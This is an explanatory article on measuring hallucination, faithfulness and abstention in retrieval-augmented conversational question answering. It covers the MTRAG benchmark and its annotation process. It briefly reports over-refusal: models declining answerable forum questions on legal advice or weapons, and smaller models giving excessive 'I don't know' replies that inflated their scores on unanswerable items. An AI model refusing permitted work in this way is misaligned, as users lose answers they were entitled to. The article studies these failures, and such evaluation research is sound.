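# Measuring hallucination and abstention in retrieval-augmented conversational question answering with human raters

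## How a retrieval-augmented assistant answers and where it goes wrong

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software. A program searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a large language model, which writes the answer. The collection may be a company's help pages, a body of case law or the open web. A language model alone can draw only on its training data, but retrieval lets it also use private or recent documents and point the reader to its sources. In conversational question answering, the user asks a series of questions, and each may depend on earlier ones. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The retrieved context is the set of passages that the search passes to the model for that turn.

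Retrieval reduces false and unsupported statements but does not eliminate them. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a deliberately difficult test of three-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had an average hallucination rate of 60% on this test without web search and about 30% with it. Definitions of "hallucination" vary. Outside programming, Fan and colleagues counted a claim as a hallucination if its cited source was wrong or did not contain the claim. Assistants also fail by declining to answer a question when the retrieved text contains the answer.

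### The museum on Sunday

Suppose a user asks, "When does the museum open on Sundays?" The search returns a year-old page from the museum's website that gives 10:00, but the museum now opens at 11:00. Here are four replies the assistant might give.

| Reply | Does the retrieved page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "10:00" | Yes | No |
| "11:00" | No | Yes |
| "9:30" | No | No |
| "I could not find this" | Gives no time, although the page does | Gives no time |

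An answer is supported, or faithful, when the retrieved context or the source it cites backs it. It is true, or factual, when it matches the world at the time it is given. "10:00" is faithful but wrong, because nobody updated the page. "9:30" has no source, so the model invented it. "11:00" contradicts the page but serves the user best; the model may have learned it in training or guessed. "I could not find this" is an abstention, a reply in which the system tells the user it lacks the information and does not then answer anyway. The abstention is unnecessary here because the page gives a time, but unlike "10:00" it does not lead the user to arrive before opening.

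The user then asks, "And on Mondays?" No passage in the collection answers that, so the model should abstain. It may instead write that the museum closes on Mondays. Many museums do, and this one may too, but nothing in the retrieved context supports the claim.

### One turn, step by step

A retrieval-augmented assistant uses the conversation so far to rewrite the newest question so that it makes sense on its own, then searches, writes a reply and often attaches citations. Each step can introduce a different error.

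| Step | Error | In the museum conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Lost reference to an earlier turn | "And on Mondays?" turns into a search for a different museum's hours |
| Search | Missed passage | The page with the opening hours exists, but the search does not return it |
| Search | Outdated passage | Last year's page comes back, with 10:00 on it |
| Generation | Misread passage | The model takes the Saturday time for the Sunday one |
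| Generation | Invented detail | "9:30" |
| Generation | Unnecessary refusal | "I could not find this", with the page in hand |
| Citation | Source that lacks the claim | "11:00", with a link to the page that gives 10:00 |

**Rewriting.** In conversation, people use pronouns and leave words out, which *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2025) discusses as coreference and ellipsis. If a user asking about a museum types "And on Mondays?", that message alone doesn't give the search program the museum's name. Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite the message as a question that stands alone. In an example from *MTRAG*, a test that Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) built at IBM Research from 110 human-written conversations, the user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?". The rewriter expands this into a question about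 the address of Apple Inc. When the team instead sent the whole conversation to the search program, it often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. ChatGPT also typically turns a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

Studies disagree on how much rewriting helps, despite its popularity. In *MTRAG-UN*, a successor test, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) measured recall at five, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the first five results. Rewriting raised recall from 0.39 to 0.52 for questions that depend on earlier turns and from 0.40 to 0.46 for questions that already stood alone. But in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026) ran a rewriting method on eight older datasets and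 found retrieval scores almost unchanged and answer scores lower on all eight. The loss therefore presumably arose when the model wrote its answer.

A bad rewrite of the user's question is hard to spot because the answer can still be true and supported. If the user mentioned two museums and the rewriter picks the wrong one, every later step can work correctly and produce an answer about the wrong museum. When a question is unclear even given the whole conversation, the assistant should ask what the user means. Rosenthal and colleagues found that models tend to choose a plausible reading and answer that instead.

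Before the assistant can search the documents, software cuts them into passages. Katsis and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 100 tokens. Cutting can separate a fact from the text around it. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry and traced its mistakes to their origin. One question was what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019. The cut had split off the sentence naming an online booking platform, and only the surrounding text reached the model. The model replied that the documents did not specify the platform. A rater would take this for excessive caution, but the model had accurately described the text it received.

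The search program then ranks the passages against the question and keeps the first few. It misses many relevant passages. The best search method that Katsis and colleagues tried had a recall at five of 0.52, even with rewriting. Leung and colleagues observe that a missed passage can lead to an incomplete answer, an invented one or a needless abstention. Some pipelines add a second ranking step, which can discard a passage that the first step found. Newer systems search several times and plan each search as they go. For these systems, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes searches misdirected by flawed reasoning from sensible searches that failed to retrieve the evidence.

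The museum page shows a different problem, because the search found the right page but the page was out of date. Leung and colleagues leave such faults in the documents out of their scheme, but they are common. In *HoH* (2025), a test built around outdated information, retrieval models returned outdated material at rates consistently above 50%. An old page about Sunday hours matches a question about Sunday hours as well as a new page does.

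The language model does not reliably catch the problem either. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the accepted answer had changed. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then gave it one outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned its correct answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. When the document was current, models followed it in 97–100% of trials. Dating the document helped little, but stating plainly when the old guidance stopped applying helped a great deal. With that statement, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. By analogy, last year's date at the foot of the museum's page would probably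 not stop the assistant from giving the old hours, but "winter hours, valid until 31 March" might.

**Generation.** The model now receives the question, the earlier turns, the passages (five in the standard setting of Katsis and colleagues) and instructions. Rosenthal and colleagues instruct the model to reply in fewer than 150 words, keep to the documents, and say "I do not have specific information" when the documents don't contain an answer.

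An assistant can retrieve the right passage and still give a wrong reply. On one dataset of forum questions, Alushi and colleagues found that the search nearly always ranked the correct passage at or near the top, yet the answers scored below 40 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers. The scores were low partly because the reference answers were informal and hard to match, and partly because the model refused to give legal advice or discuss weapons.

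Leung and colleagues give examples of the other ways generation fails. When asked for the sentences of two defendants, their system gave one correctly but misread the passages and reported that the second defendant had a right to appeal. When asked for the past medical history of a patient who had been generally healthy, it invented Parkinson's disease with tremors. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, which was not in the documents, it replied that the company had raised nothing. This turns a missing fact into a negative one, as "Closed on Mondays" would. In their automatic count of 832 errors, misreading was the most common label for 178 and invention for only 34. The count is rough, because the tool matched human labels of error type just 40.3% of the time, but it suggests that an evaluation that checks only for invented content will miss many errors.

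Unnecessary refusal can raise an assistant's score on unanswerable questions. An assistant that always replied "I could not find this" would handle the Monday question correctly. Katsis and colleagues noticed that two smaller Llama 3.1 models did better than others on unanswerable questions because they gave too many "I don't know" responses overall.

**Citation.** Many assistants attach a source to each statement, and a reader who sees a real link to a relevant page is inclined to believe the statement. Fan and colleagues checked separately whether the cited source was right and whether it contained the claim. On research questions, with web search on, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode got the source wrong for 6.4% of claims, and for 51.6% the source did not contain the claim. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 7.0% and 29.5%. In one of their examples, the model correctly references a real paper but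 says that the paper's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader can catch this kind of error only by opening the source, which OpenAI advises its users to do.

One of these errors can lead to another, and a reader can rarely tell from the reply alone which came first. Leung and colleagues labelled several hundred wrong answers by the earliest stage that failed, using the passages, the reference answer and the documents. Their best automatic method agreed with these labels 57.8% of the time.

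### What conversation adds

A rater can judge a standalone question and its answer without further context, but a follow-up such as "And on Mondays?" makes sense only after reading the earlier exchange about Sunday. Such questions are common in ordinary conversation, and Rosenthal and colleagues deliberately included them, so 45.7% of the questions in their retrieval test depend on earlier turns. Raters must therefore read the whole conversation up to the point being judged, which takes longer and leaves more room for them to interpret the question differently. Search quality may also change as the conversation goes on, falling in some datasets and rising in others.

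It is harder to decide what counts as evidence. Katsis and colleagues define a faithful answer as one faithful to the passages or to earlier turns, which reasonably allows an assistant to refer back to what it told the user. But this definition also accepts answers based on earlier inventions. Suppose the assistant made up the reply "9:30" about Sunday, and the user asks how much time that leaves before lunch at noon. "Two and a half hours" counts as faithful because it follows from the earlier turn. If raters disregard earlier replies, they avoid this problem but must mark down every legitimate reference back. The choice between these rules changes the score, so whoever writes the rating instructions has to specify one.

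Earlier replies also influence the model that reads them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) has a label for the case in which a false claim from an earlier reply is repeated or treated as true in a later one. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first replies turned up again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose over the turns where models had to cite sources. They fell in programming, apparently because the questions there became narrower. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) puts the general effect as an inequality:

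$$p(\text{correct} \mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct} \mid U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is everything the user has written up to turn $t$, and $A_{t-1}$ is the assistant's replies before that turn. On average, the model is less likely to be correct when its input includes its own earlier replies than when it includes only the user's messages. The inequality concerns tasks that a user reveals bit by bit, where an early misunderstanding stays in the input after the user has corrected it, so it need not hold for every series of factual questions.

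All this makes it hard to tell which turn caused a failure. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, planted misinterpretations in simulated conversations, so they knew exactly where each one was, unlike a rater working with real conversations. At the highest error rate they tested, their method ranked a faulty step first in 74.4% of the failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method.

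### Why people do the rating

Counting shared words is a poor way to check whether a passage supports a sentence, because phrases with different meanings can be nearly identical, such as "opens at 10:00" and "opens at 11:00". A model judge, which is a language model doing a rater's work, is better at this, but its builders must first show that it agrees with people. Katsis and colleagues compared five automatic measures with human preferences between replies. The best had a correlation of 0.33, and one, which favoured machine-written text, had a correlation of −0.17. Other judges do better on narrower tasks. The one that Fan and colleagues built agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about whether a source contained a claim. Even there, human labels were the standard, and they are slow to produce and open to dispute. The two annotators needed about ten hours for some 120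 claims. When Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students label 200 answers as current, superseded or unclear, the students disagreed on 48 of them, and a third person had to decide.

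## Choosing what counts as a hallucination

An evaluator has to define "hallucination" before writing any questions for raters, because the same answer can pass under one definition and fail under another. In an example from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

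Liu and colleagues recount that "hallucination" first referred to unsupported output. Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the original text, and summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover false statements in general, which is now the more common meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined it as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a given document and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

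### Four definitions

Under the older definition, raters compare an answer only with the material the model received and count unsupported content as hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard wording, which is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Raters need no outside knowledge to apply this definition, because the evidence is on the screen.

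Researchers divide unsupported content into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor rules out. *RHO (ρ)* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single reply about the film *X-Men 2*. The reply replaces Bryan Singer, the director according to the source, with Patrick Stewart, which is an intrinsic hallucination. It also adds "in 2004", which is extrinsic because it can't be verified from the source.

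Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations slightly differently. Their source is a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl". They call a reply extrinsic if it brings in text that matches no fact in the relevant part of the graph, and intrinsic if it joins two items from the graph that have no direct link. The same error can therefore get different labels under the two definitions. The museum's page gives 10:00, so "9:30" contradicts it and is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues. If a knowledge graph held the opening hours instead, "9:30" would match nothing there and would be extrinsic for Dziri and colleagues.

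The division matters because additions are much more common than contradictions, at least in the one large count available. Dziri and colleagues had three people label each of 1,500 replies from GPT-2, a small language model. Depending on the decoding method, 18–28% of replies were purely extrinsic hallucinations (additions) and only 2–7% were purely intrinsic (contradictions). An evaluator who counted only contradictions would have missed most of the unsupported content. Additions also take longer to check, because a rater must read the whole source to be sure it doesn't contain the added claim.

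Many researchers count any false statement as a hallucination, because people who ask a question usually want to know what is true, whether or not a particular document contains it. In medicine, for example, no single document settles every question, and a fluent but wrong explanation can mislead.

Kim and colleagues argue for a narrower definition that covers only errors stated with confidence, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. Under this definition, the wrong answer "9:30" is a hallucination, but "possibly 9:30, though I'm not sure" is not. When they asked 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

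Judging whether a reply is true takes more work than judging whether the retrieved context supports it, because the rater has to find evidence outside that context. That evidence may be disputed or may change between the reply and the rating.

**Ungrounded in the documents and in the model's training.** In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate hallucination from factual error by asking whether an answer is consistent with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Olympics, where the latest Summer Games were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it matches the training data.

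They give two reasons for this separation. Judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. The remedies also differ, because teaching a model to abstain makes it invent less without adding knowledge, whereas retrieval adds knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation and credits it to Augenstein and colleagues (2024).

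Fan and colleagues also define hallucination as a lack of grounding, and say that their definition agrees with that of Bang and colleagues. But the two definitions seem to differ on answers that are true but contradict the document. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", they call the answer a hallucination. Fan and colleagues describe a hallucination as output that neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge supports. Read literally, this would not count "Paris" as a hallucination if the model's own knowledge supports it.

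The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Bang and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with the training data, so their extrinsic rates are not comparable with those from *Neural Path Hunter* or *RHO*.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most leading models trained on it, and also ask about things that do not exist. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia proves little. They instead check answers against the sources the model cites, which in practice is close to the next definition.

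**Not attributable to an identified source.** *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a property called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The system must supply a passage $P$ along with its statement $s$, and $s$ must be understandable in the conversation. The statement is then attributable to $P$ if an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to $P$, $s$".

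Raters need to expand a follow-up answer into a full statement before judging it. In one example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old", which the rater must read as a statement about Harrison's age at the release of *Wonderwall Music*. The passage gives his date of birth and the month of release but not his age. The reply still counts as supported, because a reader can calculate his age from those dates.

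Raters apply the test strictly. One answer correctly traced the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" to the 1945 musical *Carousel*, but failed because the passage did not give the year. Raters also fail answers for misleading wording, missing context, or relying on the conversation alone. All five raters failed an answer that repeated an earlier reply about the band the Verve, because the new passage did not support it. That answer might have passed under the definition of Ji and colleagues, which accepts the conversation as a source.

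An answer can also be attributable without being useful. When a system was asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, it listed the leading bands. The passage supported the list, so the answer was attributable.

Rashkin and colleagues choose not to judge whether statements are true. They treat attribution as necessary but not sufficient for a good answer, and leave the quality of the source to a separate rating. They take this approach because concise evidence for a system's statements helps its designers and users see how well supported those statements are.

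### The museum replies under each definition

The table shows whether each reply about the museum is a hallucination under each of the four definitions. The museum now opens at 11:00 on Sundays, but the retrieved page gives 10:00. The classifications assume that every reply cites that page and that no training document gives 9:30.

| Reply | Unsupported by the page | False in the world | Ungrounded in page and training | Not attributable to the cited page |
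|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10:00" | No | Yes | No | No |
| "11:00" | Yes, intrinsic | No | Depends on the version | Yes |
| "9:30" | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I could not find this" | No | No | No | No |
| "Closed on Mondays" | Yes, extrinsic | Only if it opens on Mondays | Depends on the training data | Yes |

An evaluator would report a hallucination rate of 50% for the four Sunday replies whether "hallucination" means an unsupported reply or a false one, but would be counting a different pair of replies in each case. Only "9:30" is a hallucination under all four definitions.

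The "unsupported" and "not attributable" columns match because the search returned only one page. They would differ if it had returned several and the reply cited the wrong one. AIS also interprets a statement as of the time of the conversation. A strict rater who noticed last year's date on the page might therefore reject "According to this page, the museum opens at 10:00", which would change the "No" in the first row to "Yes".

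### How much the definition changes the result

*Wizard of Wikipedia* shows the effect of this choice on real data. It is a collection of conversations between pairs of paid participants, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. Three research groups have used different definitions of hallucination when having people rate replies from this collection or from models applied to it.

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, ran an early test of whether retrieval makes a chatbot more accurate. They collected 100 replies from each system, on topics absent from the training conversations. The raters were researchers from the authors' own laboratory. For each reply they saw the conversation, the reply that a person had originally written and the Wikipedia text which that person had used. They also saw one of the documents the system had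 retrieved, the one that shared the most words with its reply. They answered four questions:

| Quality | Question |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the reply makes sense, both by itself and as part of the conversation |
| Engagingness | Whether the reply interests the rater enough to go on talking |
| Hallucination | "Is some of the model output factually incorrect? An admixture of ideas?" |
| Knowledgeable | "Does the response contain some knowledgeable, correct information?" |

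Raters could mark a reply "unclear" if they could not decide whether it was knowledgeable or a hallucination. They found hallucination in 68.2% of replies without retrieval, and in 7.9% to 21.5% across eight configurations with retrieval. The table shows the baseline and the two systems that the researchers tried with both 5 and 25 documents. RAG-Token can draw on a different document for each word it writes, while FiD-RAG combines all the documents before it starts writing.

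| System | Documents | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The benefit of retrieval is far too large to be due to chance, but the harm from extra documents is less certain. With about 100 replies per system, chance could easily produce the 4.5-point rise for RAG-Token, but the 11.9-point rise for FiD-RAG is about two and a half times its standard error. The models are very small by present standards, so the rates themselves are now of historical interest.

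Raters were to answer yes to the "knowledgeable" and "hallucination" questions if some of the reply qualified, so one reply can be both, and the two percentages add up to more than 100. The hallucination question is about whether the content is false, not whether the retrieved documents support it, so a detail that the model made up but that happened to be true would not count. The raters could not have judged support reliably, because they saw only one of the 5 or 25 retrieved documents.

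The opposite problem occurred when FiD-RAG told a user that the footballer Thierry Henry was the current manager of Monaco. This was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, but not when they wrote the paper. The reply is a hallucination by the wording of the question, even though the model may have reported its source correctly.

The other two groups asked about support and got very different numbers. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) counted anything the supplied text could not verify as hallucination, even if it was true. Two linguists found hallucination in 62% of 200 human-written replies, and crowdworkers found it in 74.4% of the 4,000 replies they labelled. Rashkin and colleagues judged only 15.6% of human replies to questions to be attributable.

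Dziri and colleagues found that about half of the hallucinations in the human replies consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, such as "My parents are from Kentucky!" The people who wrote these replies talked about themselves because their task was to hold an engaging conversation, not because they were careless with facts. A rater would have no way to tell whether such a remark is false.

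These figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different samples and Shuster and colleagues rated only models, while the others also rated people. But most of the gap presumably comes from how each study defined hallucination, since people with Wikipedia open were probably not several times worse at avoiding falsehoods than a chatbot from 2021.

A definition also affects what developers build, because a score based only on whether the source supports a reply can reward copying. Dziri and colleagues tested a model trained to stay close to its source. It hallucinated in 36% of its replies, well below the rate for the human replies. But the linguists marked another 42% of its replies as uncooperative, mostly because the model copied large pieces of the source without fitting them to the conversation.

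### Whether retrieval errors count

If the search returns an outdated page and the model repeats it correctly, it is not obvious that the model has hallucinated. Fan and colleagues argue that evaluators should count such cases separately, because irrelevant search results, outdated training data and faulty reasoning are failures of different abilities, and each needs its own test. This is sound advice for developers, since replacing the language model will not correct an outdated page.

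They also criticise tests that count every departure from the supplied documents as a hallucination, because they think such tests partly measure whether the model can follow an instruction to use only those documents. A model that answers "11:00" from its training instead of from the page has not necessarily made anything up.

The experiment by Ahmed and colleagues described earlier supports this criticism. Instructing a model to follow the document made it far more likely to replace a correct answer with an outdated one. On a test that checks only whether the document supports the answer, the model would have looked more faithful, even though its answers had become less accurate and nothing suggests that its tendency to make things up had changed.

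An evaluator may still want the assistant to follow instructions. A company that tells its assistant to answer only from approved documents has good reason to count "11:00" as a failure. Bang and colleagues accept that when a source conflicts with a well-known fact, whether following instructions or being right matters more depends on the application.

An obvious objection to Fan and colleagues is that the user is misled either way. A visitor who arrives at 10:00 for an 11:00 opening waits an hour whether the model invented the time or read it on an old page. The old page may even do more harm, because a careful user who opens the link will see the wrong time confirmed, whereas a mismatch with the page would make them suspicious of an invented time. An evaluation that leaves out retrieval errors can therefore give a good score to a product that regularly misinforms people.

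Both arguments hold, because the user's experience depends on whether the answer is true and the repair depends on where the error arose. The evaluator can address both by labelling support and truth separately for each answer, since nobody can recover the two labels from a single "hallucination" label afterwards. Separate labels also make it easy to calculate the share of answers that are false, the share that are unsupported, and the share that are at least one of the two.

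### Matching the definition to the purpose

With limited time or money, an evaluator may have to choose one main measure.

Support is usually the best criterion for comparing language models, because every model can receive the same passages, so differences in search do not affect the result. All the models should also receive the same instruction about using outside knowledge, for the reason Fan and colleagues give.

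When an evaluation is meant to help decide whether the public should rely on a product, the truth of the answers matters most, so false answers caused by retrieval errors should count as hallucinations. Raters then need evidence other than the retrieved context, and the evaluator needs to set the date as of which answers must be true. For some questions, checking only whether the retrieved context supports the answer takes less work and is nearly as good. For example, a company's current refund policy largely determines its refund rules, so a supported answer will normally be true unless the search has found an old version.

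Attribution suits assistants whose users, such as lawyers and researchers, will check the sources. It needs a separate rating of source quality, because a statement can be attributable to a bad website. Grounding in training knowledge is mainly useful to people who study models and can either inspect the training data or ask the model about things that do not exist.

Under any definition, the evaluator should set rules for some borderline cases before rating starts. These rules should cover whether personal remarks and hedged guesses count, whether one hallucinated detail makes the whole reply a hallucination, and how to treat true claims that are missing from the retrieved text and claims that nobody can settle. Liu and colleagues would mark an unsettled claim "unknown" rather than a hallucination, whereas the definition in *RHO* would make it an extrinsic hallucination.

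Liu and colleagues also recommend that anyone who publishes a test should specify what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. For the museum, an evaluator might write that the truth is the opening time on the day of the reply, that the model could see the retrieved page, and that the real opening time takes precedence over the page. The error is then "10:00", though it would be "11:00" if the page took precedence.

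## Building test conversations with known answers

After settling on a definition, an evaluator needs conversations to apply it to. Logs of real users supply natural questions, but nobody has checked what the documents say about each one, so every rater would have to search the whole collection. Test builders do that search once, in advance. For each question, they record whether the documents answer it, mark any passages that contain the answer (the gold passages), and write a reference answer from those passages.

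*MTRAG*, the IBM test mentioned earlier, is a good case to examine in detail because its makers published their instructions, their rejection rates and a separate study of the people who wrote the conversations.

### Questioning a live system

Some older tests limit the whole conversation to passages from a single search. For others, people look for evidence only after the conversation is written. Katsis and colleagues point out that this can leave answers that don't match their evidence. For *MTRAG*, professional annotators instead chatted with a working assistant and corrected it as they went. The assistant combined Elser, a search program from Elastic, with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. It searched four collections: Wikipedia pages, forum posts about personal finance, US government web pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation.

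Each conversation began with a seed question. At every turn the annotator then did the following:

1. Write a question that continues the conversation.
2. Read the passages that the search returned, mark each as relevant or irrelevant, and search again in other words for anything missed.
3. Have the model write a new reply if the passages have changed, then correct that reply by hand.
4. Label the question by type and by whether the passages answer it fully, partly or not at all.

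A reference answer has to include everything relevant in the passages, so an annotator who corrects the reply before finding all the relevant passages may have to redo it. Nobody could change an earlier question, because later ones depended on it.

Other annotators then reviewed the 126 finished conversations. They rejected 16, for incoherence or for relying on too few passages, and repaired 264 replies in the rest. This left 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 turns, or 842 tasks, each made up of one question and all the turns before it.

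The earlier replies in each task have been repaired, so every system under test continues from the same, mostly correct, history. This makes replies easy to compare, but it hides errors that a system would carry over from its own earlier replies. For example, a system cannot repeat a claim it made up in turn two if an annotator has replaced that reply with a better one. To catch such errors, the evaluator has to let the system write every reply in the conversation, but then the prepared follow-up questions may no longer fit.

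Annotators repaired 92% of the replies before the review. They were told that good conversations contain replies in need of repair, and they could discard a question if the model answered it correctly straight away, so the 92% is not a measure of Mixtral's failure rate. A test built this way exposes weaknesses well, but it will overstate how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

Annotators judged correctness by the passages, so the "known" answers are also correct only according to the documents. Given the museum's year-old page, they would have written "10:00" as the reference answer. To measure whether answers are true as well as supported by the documents, an evaluator needs a second reference answer, checked against the facts and marked with the date of the check.

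Some reference answers are wrong even when judged only against the documents. In one *MTRAG* conversation, the user asks how many films the character Doctor Strange appears in. The reference answer lists *The Amazing Spider-Man*, but the passage describes his appearances in the comic of that name. The answer also leaves out a 1978 television film that another passage mentions. Katsis and colleagues present this task as an example of models hallucinating.

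*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors. The team had entered a task built on *MTRAG* that the IBM researchers ran at SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language processing. When the team had several language models check reference answers against the passages, it found that a notable fraction were partly wrong or misleading. One answer confused the data retention times of two IBM products. Such a check can be run before rating starts at little expense, provided that a person decides each disputed case.

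### Training and correcting the annotators

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators for about a year. One group of seven worked inside IBM, where the researchers answered their questions by chat and video call. The other group of forty worked for an outside firm, and every question and correction went through an intermediary. Accepted conversations from the IBM group became *MTRAG*.

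Both groups began with a pilot, and both wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers asked for questions that would draw on new passages and defeat the model's first attempt, and showed weak turns next to improved versions. They also changed the software. It now gave hints while an annotator worked, for example when the passages were too alike, and showed a checklist before accepting a conversation. The averages per conversation rose in both groups:

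| Average per conversation | Outside firm, pilot | Outside firm, main phase | IBM, pilot | IBM, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Repaired replies | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Distinct relevant passages | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 17.1 |

Much of the gap between the groups in the main phase comes from conversation length. The IBM annotators repaired 0.92 replies per turn and the outside annotators 0.71. The outside figures also make that group's work look better than it was, because the firm's own checkers had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations.

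Before the manual review, the software commented on each conversation automatically. One check compared the number of distinct relevant passages, $P$, with the number of questions, $Q$:

$$P \ge 2(Q-1)$$

A conversation with eight questions needed at least 14 distinct passages. The IBM annotators accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of those from the outside firm. They may have been more lenient towards work written to the standards they had learned.

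Practice did not make up for missing feedback. In a survey, all seven IBM annotators put the steps of a turn in the right order, but three of the ten outside annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations did not.

This was not a controlled experiment, so the difference between the groups cannot be attributed entirely to direct feedback. IBM paid its own annotators by the hour but paid the outside annotators per accepted conversation, which rewards short ones. The IBM group was also older and mostly more experienced. Still, the researchers sensibly recommend that the larger, more distant group write the conversations and the closely supervised group review them.

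In the study, an IBM annotator took 60–75 minutes to write a conversation and 30–45 minutes to review one. At that pace, writing and reviewing a set of 126 conversations takes roughly 190 to 250 hours.

### How the search program shapes the test

*MTRAG* exposed a weakness in search that a test of single questions would have missed. With rewritten questions, Elser's recall at five was 0.89 on first turns and 0.47 on later ones.

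Later questions' reliance on earlier ones accounts for little of the drop in recall. Among later turns, recall was 0.42 for questions that needed the earlier conversation and 0.48 for those that made sense alone. The annotators' methods may explain more. Opening questions came from existing question-answering datasets or from annotators who had a particular document in front of them, so a closely matching passage was likely to exist. Later in a conversation, annotators tried to bring in new passages and searched for them with several different queries, so some of the resulting gold passages may be hard to find from the question alone. The published figures do not separate this effect from the difficulty of conversation itself.

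The gold passages also favour Elser over its competitors, since annotators saw mainly what Elser found. If another program returns a useful passage that the annotators never saw, the test counts it as a miss. Katsis and colleagues warn of this bias. The results for *MTRAG-UN*, which Rosenthal and colleagues built with the same search program, are consistent with it. Elser's recall at five was 0.49, against 0.40 for the best of three alternatives.

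Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, compared Elser with other search programs on *MTRAG* and found it 8.6 points ahead. They won the retrieval part of the competition by sending five rewrites of each question to Elser alone, which raised recall at five on *MTRAG* from 0.483 to 0.607. Adding other search programs made the top results worse. Elser may be better on these collections, but a test built partly with Elser can't establish that. The test would be fairer if annotators saw the pooled results of several search programs.

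The model that drafts the replies also affects their final wording, because annotators edit its drafts instead of writing from scratch. In *MTRAG*, the drafts and the edited replies scored 60.7 on a 100-point measure of shared word sequences. Katsis and colleagues therefore left Mixtral 8x7B, which wrote the drafts, out of their comparison of models.

### Questions that need something other than an answer

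Only 55 of the 842 tasks in *MTRAG* are unanswerable, about 7%. The instructions called for around 25%, but also for no more than two in a conversation and for most conversations to be completely answerable. This small sample makes results on unanswerable tasks imprecise. If a model declines 20% of them, that rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

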